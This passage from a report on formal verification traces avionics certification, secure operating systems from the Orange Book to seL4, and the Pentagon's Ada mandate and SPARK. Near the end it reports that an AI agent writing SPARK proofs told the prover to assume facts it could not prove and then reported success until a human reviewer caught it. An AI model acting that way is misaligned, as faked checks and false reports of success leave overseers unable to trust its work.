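Giving up recursion and requests for extra memory is a modest sacrifice for flight control software, which repeats similar calculations in every cycle. Developers of embedded software had largely accepted it already. Miné notes that they generally avoid both features and often forbid them. Blanchet and colleagues were not allowed to ask for any changes to the code they analysed, so Astrée required almost no further loss of capability. Like PERF in Paris, it succeeded in verifying existing software because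 that software was already unusually simple.

Miné writes that Astrée accepts many C programs but cannot analyse most of them precisely and efficiently. The original version could not handle programs that run several tasks at once, including other software on the same aircraft. *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) describes work still under way at Airbus to extend the method to such programs, more than a decade after the first results.

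### What DO-178C changed

Work on a new standard, DO-178C, began in 2005. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012), a presentation by a US avionics manufacturer, gives 2008 as the intended completion date, but the standard came out only in late 2011. The committee left the core of the standard mostly unchanged and put the rules for proof in a supplement, DO-333, which lets a manufacturer use proof in place of some tests without asking for special treatment.

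Four activities replace measuring code coverage. First, the manufacturer must prove each requirement and justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send. It must also show that the requirements are complete, meaning they state the correct output for every input. For the rudder function, requiring only that the output lie between −25 and 25 would not be enough.

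The manufacturer must then show that each output depends only on the inputs specified in the design. Finally, people must look for code that serves no requirement. DO-333 calls for a review or non-formal analysis here, because a practical formal tool would miss some of this code. Tests on the real hardware are still compulsory.

### Research money, the standard and the spread of proof

Public research programmes supported much of the work on the tools. The EU's DAEDALUS project ran from October 2000 to September 2002 and developed abstract interpretation for critical software. A French programme for software research then funded the ASTREE project from 2003 to 2005. French public money also supported work on proving groups of functions together, and CAT and U3CAT, two projects behind Caveat's successor, Frama-C. Airbus contributed engineers, real code and a place to try out the results.

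The tools kept improving. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes a collaboration between CEA and Airbus to raise the share of proofs that Frama-C completes automatically.

Airbus had been replacing unit tests with proof for nine years when DO-178C appeared, which is evidence against crediting the standard, rather than this funding, for the adoption of formal verification. The membership list in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO-178C* (2011) shows that engineers from Airbus and Dassault Aviation helped write the supplement, DO-333, alongside staff from NASA and the US and European regulators. DO-333 largely made official what early users had already worked out.

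Permission to skip tests did matter, however. Souyris and colleagues wrote in 2009 that every formal technique Airbus had introduced by then had earned credit towards certification. Airbus got that credit under the old standard because it was large and patient enough to negotiate for it. DO-178C offers the same credit to manufacturers with less influence.

A rough comparison also suggests that the rules were not enough on their own. US and European manufacturers work to the same standard, yet the best-documented uses of proof are at Airbus and Dassault, which both have close links to publicly funded French laboratories. There are exceptions, such as Lockheed Martin, which used SPARK, a form of Ada designed for proof, on the C-130J transport aircraft in 1997, according to Military Embedded Systems. Airbus also relied on computerised flight controls earlier than its rivals, so it had more reason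 to invest in proof, and other companies may publish less. The most likely explanation is that research funding made proof practical and certification credit made it worth paying for. The standard made that credit easier to obtain, but there is little public evidence that it brought in many new users.

*Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012) reports that testing was still the usual method just after DO-178C appeared. At Airbus, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018) judged in *Formalise to automate* that formal techniques were mature enough for large-scale use. Elsewhere, published examples are scattered. A manufacturer with an approved test process has good reasons to keep it. DO-178C allows proof but does not require it, and companies negotiate the certification of each aircraft separately, so an unfamiliar method adds a risk of delay.

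The savings also take time. Dassault has experimented since 2004 with proving that abnormal inputs cannot upset the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. Moy and Ledinot report that the manual analysis takes about a person-month for every software release. Setting up the automatic proof takes about as long and needs a specialist, so the first release saves nothing and each later one saves about a person-month. A company that expects few updates or has no such specialist would gain little.

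### Neural networks in the cockpit

Neural networks, which underlie frontier models, don't fit this certification system. Engineers can trace each piece of ordinary avionics code back to a requirement, but nobody can do that with the numbers that training produces.

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been working on this problem since 2019. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the draft standard, the first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and the learning must end before the network enters service. A network that kept learning in flight would differ from the one the regulator approved.

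The draft also excludes any function that needs an assurance level above C. Manufacturers could use it to certify a network for a task whose failure would give the pilots more work, but not for one whose failure might cause a crash. Researchers have proved some properties of small networks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, but the draft relies mainly on measured performance, with agreed limits on acceptable error. Levels A and B cover many of the most valuable functions, so excluding them gives developers a commercial reason to make networks more verifiable. For now, though, developers could not use the standard to certify a network at those levels, even with unusually strong proofs.

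The first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and SAE and EUROCAE missed their June 2026 publication target. In late October, the working group's page on the EUROCAE website, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing rules for AI, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released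 draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) said that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" but acknowledged that requirements may not fully describe how a trained system behaves. It suggested that regulators ask whether the training data represent real operations, whether the model copes with unfamiliar inputs, and how the operator would notice if performance declined in service.

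## Secure operating systems, from the Orange Book to seL4

In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense tried to create a commercial market for computers with provably secure designs. It published a grading scheme, offered to evaluate manufacturers' products and expected its own agencies to buy the best ones. Few agencies bought them, and most of the manufacturers gave up. A second attempt grew out of an Australian research project that in 2009 completed a kind of proof the Department had put off as too hard.

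### From research contracts to a grading scheme

In the 1960s, computers began to serve many users at once. One machine might hold secret files while people without clearance worked at its terminals, and nobody could be sure that the operating system kept those users out of the files. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts that teams that tried to break into these systems always succeeded, even after the makers had spent heavily on repairs. In 1972 an expert panel estimated that the lack of a secure shared computer cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research programme.

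The panel wanted a security kernel, a small program underneath the rest of the operating system that checks every attempt to read or write data. If the kernel is correct, the other software can be faulty or even hostile without leaking secrets, so only the kernel needs a proof.

Research money produced prototypes but hardly any products. The Air Force's funding stopped abruptly in 1976. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (now DARPA), paid for at least four more projects, including one at the University of California, Los Angeles, that verified 35 to 40 per cent of its kernel and never finished. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, points out that the developers were government contractors rather than companies that sold computers. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official responsible, changed the strategy so that commercial manufacturers would build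 security into their normal products and a government centre would judge the results.

### What the Orange Book asked for

The centre's criteria became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of their cover. The first official version appeared in 1983 and the definitive one, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, in 1985. Class D, for systems with minimal protection, ranked below the classes in this table. The counts come from Lipner's figures and include repeat evaluations of the same product.

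| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users decide who may see their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a log of each user's actions, clearing of reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A simpler core, with a convincing argument that its design fits the model | 5 |
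| A1 | The same functions as B3, with a formally specified and verified design | 4 |

The rules from B1 up came from a model by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula. A program may not read data above its own secrecy level, and a program that has read secret data may not write to a less secret file. The second rule stops a hostile program from copying a secret file into a public one, even if the person running the program is allowed to read the secret file.

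Real systems could not follow these rules everywhere. A program that manages a shared printer must handle documents at every level, so it needs permission to break the second rule. The developers then had to verify that program as well as the kernel.

For class A1, a manufacturer had to write a formal model of the security rules and prove that it was consistent. It then had to write a formal specification of the kernel's design and give evidence that the design obeyed the model, using formal methods wherever suitable tools existed. It could compare the code with the specification informally.

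The manufacturer also had to search for covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the model does not cover. Suppose a top-secret program and an uncleared program can both open the same public file, and the system refuses changes while anyone is reading it. The top-secret program can signal a 1 by reading the file and a 0 by leaving it alone, and the uncleared program can tell which by trying to write to the file, without either program breaking a rule. Developers could rarely close all such channels without slowing the machine for everyone, so the Orange Book let them keep a channel if they measured its capacity and justified it. Its guidance accepted less than one bit per second in most settings. At one bit per second, a program could leak a 56-bit key for the US encryption standard of the time in under a minute.

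### Why the proof stopped at the design

Early drafts of the Orange Book included a class A2, which would have extended the proof to the code, but it was dropped because the tools were too slow. On one successful project of about 4,000 lines, trained specialists each verified two to six lines a day. At that rate, the 10,000-line kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, would have needed roughly 8 to 23 person-years of code proof, and probably fewer than 200 people could do such work.

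Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading automatic provers, called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof". They objected that one team could write the code while another wrote a specification that the finished program might not match. This happened on one early project at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, where the programmers finished first and the proof team ended up deriving its specification from the code.

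Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended proving only the design. He argued that proving the code was pointless if the specification was wrong, and that finding design flaws brought the quickest benefit. He added that by the time anyone had proved the whole system, the manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead. His argument was reasonable for the tools of the time, but it meant that buyers paid for a proof that did not cover the program they would run.

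### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, aimed for an A1 rating with a security kernel for its VAX machines. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine could run one of Digital's ordinary operating systems, so customers could keep much of their existing software while the kernel kept secrecy levels separate.

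The company conceived the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984. Its engineers worked on a machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network. They organised the kernel in layers and tried to keep it small, but it grew to almost 50,000 executable statements. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) discusses layering and kernel size among its lessons from the project. The team never completed the formal specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines. Its members admitted that proof and programming had not been as closely coupled as they wanted, but they were still confident of an A1 rating.

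Full trials with outside customers began only in late 1989. The trials went well, but by then the VAX model that the kernel ran on was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and potential customers complained. Many of them had also moved from shared computers to individual workstations, which made a secure shared computer less useful. Part of the performance penalty therefore came from the years spent on development, in addition to any slowdown from the security checks.

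Digital cancelled the product in 1990. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling made more sense than selling at a loss. Export rules for systems at B3 and A1 would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. The missing features could have been added, but Lipner did not expect sales to cover the cost. Some colleagues thought there were enough potential users. Lipner had no obvious bias against secure operating systems, since he had helped review the Orange Book.

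### Why the promised demand never came

Honeywell's experience gives a rare estimate of how much demand formal verification alone would add. SCOMP sold fewer than 30 units in its original version and never broke even. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3. The two classes required the same functions, so the estimate reflected almost entirely the added demand for a formally verified design. Honeywell stopped its formal work and aimed for B3.

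MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Getting a high security rating took years and made a product expensive, and competitors meanwhile released newer machines without one. Government agencies wrote strong security requirements into their tenders, then waived or weakened them and bought the newer machines. Sales of highly rated systems stayed low, which raised the cost of each one further. Blacker, a network security system, entered development in 1984 and received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of detailed evaluation.

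The evaluations were also hard to predict, even at the lower grades. IBM had expected a C2 rating for its RACF security product but received C1 in 1984, apparently because RACF did not guarantee that new files were free of old data. According to Lipner, government evaluators later demanded design documents that manufacturers thought the criteria did not require at C2 or B1. The two sides also argued over which parts of a system the rules covered. A manufacturer could therefore spend years on a product without knowing what would be enough to pass.

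The government's help with proof tools could also be a burden. Developers of approved tools had to convert them to run on Multics, the shared system that the evaluation centre used, while the rest of the industry was moving to stand-alone machines. Export controls then restricted who could use the tools. Walker complained that the officials who should have promoted the technology were killing it.

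By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, SCOMP and Multics, had passed evaluation at B2 or above. The government had already turned to a more modest goal, "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, and evaluations rose to 17 in 1994. Over the whole period, 60 of the 76 evaluations were at C2 or B1.

The requirement worked at a level manufacturers could reach by modifying products they already sold. Lipner says agencies complied more or less by default, because most ordinary commercial systems went through a C2 evaluation. He leaves open whether manufacturers would have added the same features anyway. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began finding security holes in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better than unevaluated ones.

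Civilian buyers did not make up for the missing military ones. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to data than about secrecy levels, and few companies had anything like the military's system of clearances. The rules could hinder military work too, and a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable in a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with secure messaging. Buyers therefore rejected these systems partly because of what the specification required, and better proof tools would not have changed that.

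The Department of Defense had overestimated its power as a customer. It had once dominated the computer market, but *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later National Security Agency project, concedes that the government market had become far too small to influence successful commercial vendors. Even national security agencies chose commercial products for their features and low price, despite repeated warnings about security. The shift to commercial software also weakened the Pentagon's requirement to program in Ada. The end of the Cold War tightened budgets but was not the main cause, because SCOMP's poor sales and the weakened tenders came earlier.

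### seL4 and a proof of the code

The second attempt started with a much smaller kernel. NICTA, a publicly funded research centre in Australia, developed seL4, a microkernel, which manages only basics such as memory, access rights, processor time and messages between programs. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside the kernel, where their faults cannot corrupt it.

The designers first wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. The proof team could start on the prototype while the designers were still changing it, which avoided the split between proof and programming that had troubled the A1 projects. The team then used Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, to prove a chain of refinements between three versions of the kernel. The first is an abstract specification of what each kernel operation must achieve, the second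 is derived from the Haskell prototype and describes how, and the third is the C code. As with the B method on line 14, the proof shows that each version does only what the one before it allows.

seL4's designers made the kernel easier to verify by having it handle one request at a time and accept interrupts only at a few chosen points. The proof therefore does not have to consider every possible interleaving of events, but urgent signals may have to wait a little longer.

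The kernel described in *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Its proof took 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team expected that proving a similar kernel would take them only 6 person-years.

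Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its proof began, and the proof revealed another 144. As with the Paris train software, ordinary methods had missed many defects, although this code was newer and less tested.

The verified kernel was also nearly as fast as its rivals. Sending a message from one program to another took 224 processor cycles on seL4, about 9 per cent more than the 206 on OKL4, a related commercial kernel that used hand-written assembly code for this task. Message speed is the usual measure of microkernel performance because almost everything in such a system depends on messages. Most of seL4's capability penalty therefore lay in the labour of the proof and in the parts of the system left for others to build.

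At 220 working days a year, the team verified between 2 and 3.6 lines of C per person per day, depending on whether the work on tools counts. That is no faster than the two to six lines a day of the 1980s. The comparison is rough, since kernel code in C is particularly hard to verify and the seL4 proof covered the kernel's full behaviour. Still, it suggests that code proof became feasible for an operating system largely because the team chose a kernel about a sixth the size of Digital's and had long-term public funding. Better tools helped the team attempt a harder proof but did not make the work quick.

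The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work proved that the compiled program matched the C code on one type of ARM processor, so users of that version no longer had to trust the compiler. Researchers also proved that a suitably configured kernel keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data. That proof does not cover timing leaks, a kind of covert channel that also troubled the A1 developers. The kernel also enforces whatever access rights an engineer gives it, even if they let a camera program control the engine.

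### HACMS and the helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether this kind of software could protect real vehicles. It began in 2012 and ran for four and a half years. Some teams built verified control software, and others worked on operating systems or on tools for combining verified parts. A separate "red team" of professional hackers attacked the results. The vehicles included a small quadcopter, ground vehicles and an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter.

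Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, told Big Think that engineers verify a thin base layer completely, run ordinary software on top of it, and then prove that this software cannot affect the rest of the system, whatever it does. On the helicopter, seL4 provided much of the base, and the existing software kept running in virtual machines. The engineers could then move the most important functions out one by one and replace them with verified code.

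At the start, the red team could take over the quadcopter. After the first phase, it could not do so in six weeks, even with access to the design and source code. On the Little Bird, the hackers began with control of the virtual machine that ran the camera software, and they still could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. As the Air Force had learned in the 1970s, a failed attack proves little on its own, because the attackers may have lacked skill or time. These attacks were more useful because they tested the assumptions behind a proof.

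The retrofit also carried a much smaller capability penalty than the one that had hurt the A1 products, because Boeing could keep its existing software and still gain a strong guarantee about a few critical functions. But HACMS was supply-side funding, so nobody had to buy the result. ARIA, a British research agency that Fisher was due to lead from February 2026, later used HACMS as a precedent for its own programme on AI.

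### Tools, users and money since HACMS

Formal methods had a bad reputation among engineers. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* quotes the US standards agency NIST as saying they were known for taking far too long and "requiring a PhD" to use. DARPA's later programmes try to reduce the time and expertise needed. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* lists several of them, including CASE, which helps engineers design systems that withstand cyberattacks, and V-SPELLS, which helps them modernise large old programs. PROVERS aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers. One of its teams, led by the aerospace company Collins, uses seL4.

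Funding for seL4 has been less stable than the project's reputation suggests. CSIRO, the Australian national research agency that had absorbed NICTA, dropped the seL4 research group in 2021. Some of its members continued at the University of New South Wales, and others founded a company, Proofcraft, that maintains and extends the proofs. The seL4 Foundation, set up in 2020, collects fees from member companies. DARPA has remained an important funder, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has paid to extend the proof to newer 64-bit ARM processors.

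Most early users of seL4 worked in defence and other high-security fields. Its largest commercial use is probably in electric cars, where the Chinese manufacturer NIO has built part of its SkyOS vehicle software on it. No government required NIO to use a kernel with a proof, so its choice is better evidence of commercial demand than a military demonstration. But a fast, small, well-isolated kernel is useful in a car even without a proof, so we can't tell from this choice how much NIO would have paid for the proof.

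OKL4, the commercial kernel that was slightly faster in 2009, had no such proof, yet it shipped in more than a billion phones, mostly inside the chips that handle the radio connection. Manufacturers were willing to adopt a microkernel when it solved a practical problem, and they did not insist on verification.

Verified kernels still have a small share of the market, mainly because a kernel is only a small part of an operating system. Linux comes with drivers for thousands of devices, a huge stock of compatible programs and many engineers who know it. A company that chooses seL4 has to build or adapt much of this software itself, or run Linux in a virtual machine on top. The proofs also apply only to particular processors and settings, and through 2025 they did not cover a kernel running across several processor cores, which most modern devices need. Anyone who changes the verified code must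 also repair the proof.

Proofs, at least, may be getting easier to write. Booz Allen's *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy* describes a method in which a language model drafts a proof and a formal tool checks it. With this method, extending seL4's proofs to new processors and features could take much less work. A buyer would still have to write the missing drivers and port existing software to seL4.

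## The Pentagon's Ada requirement

The US Department of Defense paid for a new programming language, Ada, whose compilers catch many mistakes that other languages' compilers miss. It required Ada for most new software from 1987 and dropped the requirement ten years later. Requiring Ada was a much milder step than the Orange Book's proof requirements, and the Department wanted the language largely to save money. But Ada was easier to check than its rivals, and a subset called SPARK later made full proof practical.

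### From 450 languages to one

In the 1970s, Defense Department programmers used at least 450 languages and dialects, according to an estimate quoted in the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997). Often only the company that had built a system could maintain it, and few languages had enough users to justify building good tools. Between 1968 and 1973, the total cost of the Department's computer systems rose by 51 per cent, even though hardware was getting much cheaper.

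The Department of Defense wanted one language for embedded software, which runs inside weapons and vehicles. No existing language met its requirements, so it paid for a new one, Ada, which appeared in 1980. A revision in 1995 cost it $29 million to $35 million, and the original probably cost much more.

A 1983 policy required Ada for new mission-critical software, but the tools were immature and many contracts still used other languages. In 1987 a broader directive made Ada the single language for weapons, intelligence and command systems. Other software had to use it too, unless another approved language would cost less over the system's life. Exceptions required a waiver.

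Congress then wrote the rule into law. After 1 June 1991, all the Department's software had to be written in Ada "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption. *Legislative Mandate for Ada* (Feldman, 1990) quotes the legislators' explanation, in which they complained that the Department still used too many other languages and was delaying the savings. *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the Navy had applied the earlier policy only to weapons, while the Army and Air Force had also applied it to information systems. The services also disagreed about when a project needed a waiver.

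### An error that Ada catches and C does not

Suppose an aircraft has four fuel tanks, numbered 0 to 3, and a program keeps a list of their levels. A faulty sensor reports a level of 80 for tank 4, which doesn't exist. If the program is written in C, Ada's most popular rival, it will typically write the 80 into whatever memory comes after the list. If that memory holds the autopilot's target altitude, the target becomes 80 and the program keeps running.

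In Ada, the programmer declares a type for tank numbers that runs from 0 to 3. The running program checks each incoming number against this range and, if the number is outside it, raises an error before writing anything. The programmer decides how the program responds, for example by ignoring the reading and warning the pilot.

Ada's strong typing also catches some mistakes before the program runs. If a programmer passes an engine number where the program expects a tank number, the compiler can reject the code even though both are small whole numbers. A C compiler accepts the code because C treats the two as the same type. Separate tools can find many such errors in C, but programmers have to buy and use them.

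Ada also divides each module into an interface, which lists what other code may use, and a body, which implements it. The compiler checks every use against the interface, so one team can check its code before another team has finished. In C and C++, outside code can get around a module's interface and reach its internal variables.

Software that detects an error in flight must also respond to it sensibly. In June 1996, Ada software in the guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket detected a number too large to convert to a smaller format. The software's designers had assumed that any such error meant a hardware fault, so the guidance computer shut itself down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

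### How SPARK went on to proof

SPARK avoids this danger by proving in advance that none of these checks can fail. Researchers at the University of Southampton began the work that led to it in the mid-1980s. They chose Ada because its types and separate interfaces already provided much of the information a prover requires, and they left out the features hardest to analyse.

In the fuel program, SPARK's prover checks whether a number outside 0 to 3 could reach the list. If the sensor can send anything from 0 to 255, the proof fails. The programmer adds a line that discards readings above 3, and the proof succeeds for all 256 possible values. Programmers can also write contracts, which are before-and-after statements like those used on SACEM.

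The main sacrifice was pointers, which are variables that hold the memory address of other data. Two pointers can hold the same address. If a program sets x to 1 and then y to 2, x is still 1 unless both names refer to the same memory. A prover would have to account for that possibility at every step, so SPARK banned pointers altogether. *Safe Pointers in SPARK 2014* (Jaloyan, 2017) called this the language's main limitation and said it could force programmers into complex workarounds.

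SPARK gained pointers in 2019, when its developers adopted the ownership rule popularized by Rust, a newer memory-safe language. The rule allows only one name at a time to control a piece of data. *Recursive Data Structures in SPARK* says that adding pointers had "just seemed impossible" before then. Some common structures, such as lists with links in both directions, still break the rule.

Programmers using SPARK can choose how much to prove. In *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* (2024), SPARK's developers recommend proving at least that a program has no run-time errors, which they say usually takes little extra work. Fully proving what a program does takes much more work. For one library of search trees, the contracts were twice as long as the code, and the extra code that guided the prover was five times as long.

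A proved program can also be faster, since it can safely run with run-time checks turned off. SPARKNaCl, a SPARK version of a small cryptographic library written in C, produces a digital signature more than three times as fast as the original on one type of processor. That comparison overstates SPARK's advantage, because the C version was written to be very short rather than fast.

### The 1997 study

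In 1996 Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defense in charge of computing, asked the National Research Council to review the policy. Its committee concluded that Ada gave the Department a real advantage in "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare. It relied partly on comparisons of language features and partly on project data, including these figures from two analysts, Zeigler and Reifer:

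| Projects | Cost per line, Ada | Cost per line, C | Defects per 1,000 lines, Ada | Defects per 1,000 lines, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and tools (Zeigler) | $6.60 | $10.50 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Embedded weapon systems (Reifer) | $150 | $175 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Military information systems (Reifer) | $30 | $25 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

Zeigler's study is the most careful of these. It covers one large product with more than a million lines in each language, and it adjusts for a line of Ada doing slightly less than a line of C. After that adjustment, C still cost 1.37 times as much per feature and had 5.9 times as many defects. But Zeigler worked for Rational, which sold Ada compilers, and the committee included people from Rational and another Ada vendor. Reifer's data were proprietary, so outsiders could not check them.

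Other evidence was less favourable to Ada. Boeing chose Ada as its preferred language in 1985 and used it for 60 per cent of the systems on the 777 airliner, but found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems it had. NASA's Ada programs had less than half the defect rate of its Fortran programs. Yet both NASA and Zeigler concluded that other factors, such as how often programmers reused code, mattered more than the language.

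The National Research Council acknowledged that projects counted lines of code and defects differently, and that perhaps only the good ones reported their results. It judged the evidence sufficient to conclude that Ada reduced defects, but not that it reduced costs. That judgment seems about right. It also means that the Department had enforced a language policy for a decade without collecting the data to evaluate it.

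Enforcement was also weak. The trade journalist John Keller called it "lackluster and spotty". The committee learned of only 31 waivers since 1992, far too few to cover all the projects that used other languages, so many of those projects had ignored the waiver process. In 1994, C made up 22 per cent of the mission-critical code in Ada's class of languages, against 33 per cent for Ada, although the Department had never approved C. Other managers chose Ada where it made little sense because they feared that asking for a waiver would look bad.

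The committee also thought the requirement was far too broad. Finance, logistics and office systems increasingly depended on commercial products, and requiring Ada for them put the Department at a disadvantage. The committee recommended keeping the requirement for warfighting software and dropping it elsewhere.

The National Research Council then gave the Department a choice between spending about $15 million a year on Ada and dropping the requirement. Of that money, $8 million would have gone to tools and technology for critical software. The Council saw the spending as a supplement to an Ada market worth about $200 million a year. The Department had over 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons, so the spending would have come to about 30 cents a line per year. At Reifer's $150 a line, rewriting that much code would have cost $7.5 billion.

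The Department of Defense dropped the Ada requirement on 29 April 1997, when Paige (1997), in *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, told the services to choose languages on engineering grounds and to stop asking for waivers. Brown (1997), in *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*, confirmed that this removed the requirement itself, including for weapons. Paige had argued that engineers would accept Ada more readily if it wasn't forced on them.

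Paige's memo changed the Department's policy but could not repeal the law. An Air Force legal memo that Garlington (1996) posted as *AFMC Position on Ada Law* describes the law as permanent unless Congress revised or repealed it. The law's cost-effectiveness clause and exemptions probably allowed the Department to stop applying it.

Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reports that the Department also requested no money for its Ada office in the 1998 budget and planned to close it that September. The office had been spending about $4 million a year. Vendors took over some of its work, including compiler testing.

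### Why Ada did not spread further

Poor early compilers did lasting damage to Ada's adoption. Usable ones arrived several years after the language, and they were slow and expensive. In Keller (2000), *Ada business rebounds in post-mandate software world*, an engineer at an Ada vendor recalls that the Department's own attempt at a compiler was a technological disaster. Many organisations tried Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and invested in other languages. By 1996 Ada's compilers were as good as those for rival languages, and one of them, GNAT, was free, but few of those organisations would reconsider. This is the kind of lock-in that Arthur described. RATP had avoided the problem in Paris by paying for better tools before its requirement took effect.

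Poor compilers cannot be why the Department gave up the requirement in 1997, though, because the tools were better than ever by then. High cost is not a convincing reason either, at least for weapons, where the limited data suggest that Ada was slightly cheaper. The timing of the costs may have mattered more. A project had to pay for compilers and training immediately, while many of the benefits came years later in maintenance.

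Commercial software best explains why Ada failed outside weapons. Programmers no longer wrote payroll or logistics systems from scratch. They assembled them from databases and other products, whose makers supplied interfaces for C first and for Ada months or years later, if at all. When the Department adopted a policy of buying commercial products wherever possible, many contractors took it as permission to abandon Ada, according to Keller. This explanation applies much less to weapons, which had few commercial equivalents.

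The Department had expected its own purchases to draw in everyone else, as it had with secure operating systems, but its shrinking share of the market made this harder. Ada accounted for only about 2 per cent of US applications, and only 6 of the 53 leading US computer science departments taught it. Specialising in Ada was a career risk for engineers. In a sample of newspaper job advertisements, fewer than 3 per cent of the references to languages and tools were to Ada, compared with more than 23 per cent each for C and C++.

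The Defense Department paid for Ada and its revision, and C had pulled far ahead before the Department cut its support. Ada's supporters often blame the Department for requiring the language without investing in it, but this is fair only of the end, when the Department planned to cut a $10 million support budget to almost nothing while the requirement was still in force. The committee expected $15 million a year to keep good tools available for weapons, not to make Ada popular, which would have been much harder.

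A requirement limited to weapons from the start would probably have lasted longer. It would have covered the projects where Ada had the clearest advantage, and officials would have had fewer waiver requests to judge. Engineers who had good reasons to use another language resented the broad requirement, and contractors learned that they could ignore it.

### Who uses Ada and SPARK now

Ada remained in use after it lost the Pentagon's sponsorship. In 2000 one vendor told Keller that its Ada business was growing by 40 to 50 per cent a year, though partly because competitors were leaving the market. The vendor's tools were in use on upgrades to the B-1B and B-52 bombers. Ada found lasting use in work where failures are expensive and programs last for decades, including the software for Paris trains that the B method's translator generates.

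SPARK found its first large users in European defence and aviation. In the early 1990s, the Eurofighter Typhoon programme chose it for all of its most critical systems, although provers were then so limited that engineers initially used only the restricted language and simpler checks. Lockheed used SPARK on the C-130J, and Croxford and Sutton's *Breaking Through the V and V Bottleneck* presented it as a way to avoid the cost of finding errors late. Since 2011, Britain's air traffic controllers have relied on iFACTS, a system with more than 200,000 lines of SPARK that its developers proved free of run-time errors. SPARK's tools can also supply evidence for the European railway standard.

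In 2019, the chipmaker NVIDIA began using SPARK for selected firmware, the software built into its chips. It has since extended SPARK to several teams and set up its own training programme. AdaCore, which sells the tools, reports on its page *Build Software that Matters* that the medical device company Hillrom moved its heart-monitoring algorithms from C++ to Ada and SPARK. NVIDIA chose SPARK long after the Pentagon's requirement had ended, because it wanted better security without a large increase in development time. Still, it took about three decades of work on SPARK to make that choice attractive.

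AI may now be reducing the labour further. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents at the German security company secunet wrote and proved most of a collection of nearly 78,000 lines of SPARK. One encryption module took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable one. This is a single comparison, and for most modules the agents proved only the absence of run-time errors.

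Most of the remaining faults were in behavior that nobody had specified. In one program, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order of the fields, and the mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independent program. In another module, an agent told the prover to assume facts that it could not prove, then reported success, but a human reviewer caught the problem.

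AdaCore no longer relies on Ada alone. In November 2026, Barker reported in *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust* that the company was working with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University on Verus, a proof tool for Rust.

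## Memory-safe languages and Rust

Rust now makes up about half of the net new systems code that Google writes for Android. Its compiler proves one property, memory safety, for most of a program, and programmers don't have to write a specification first. Companies paid for most of Rust's development, and governments began to recommend memory-safe languages only after the shift to them had started.

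### Memory errors and the cost of garbage collection

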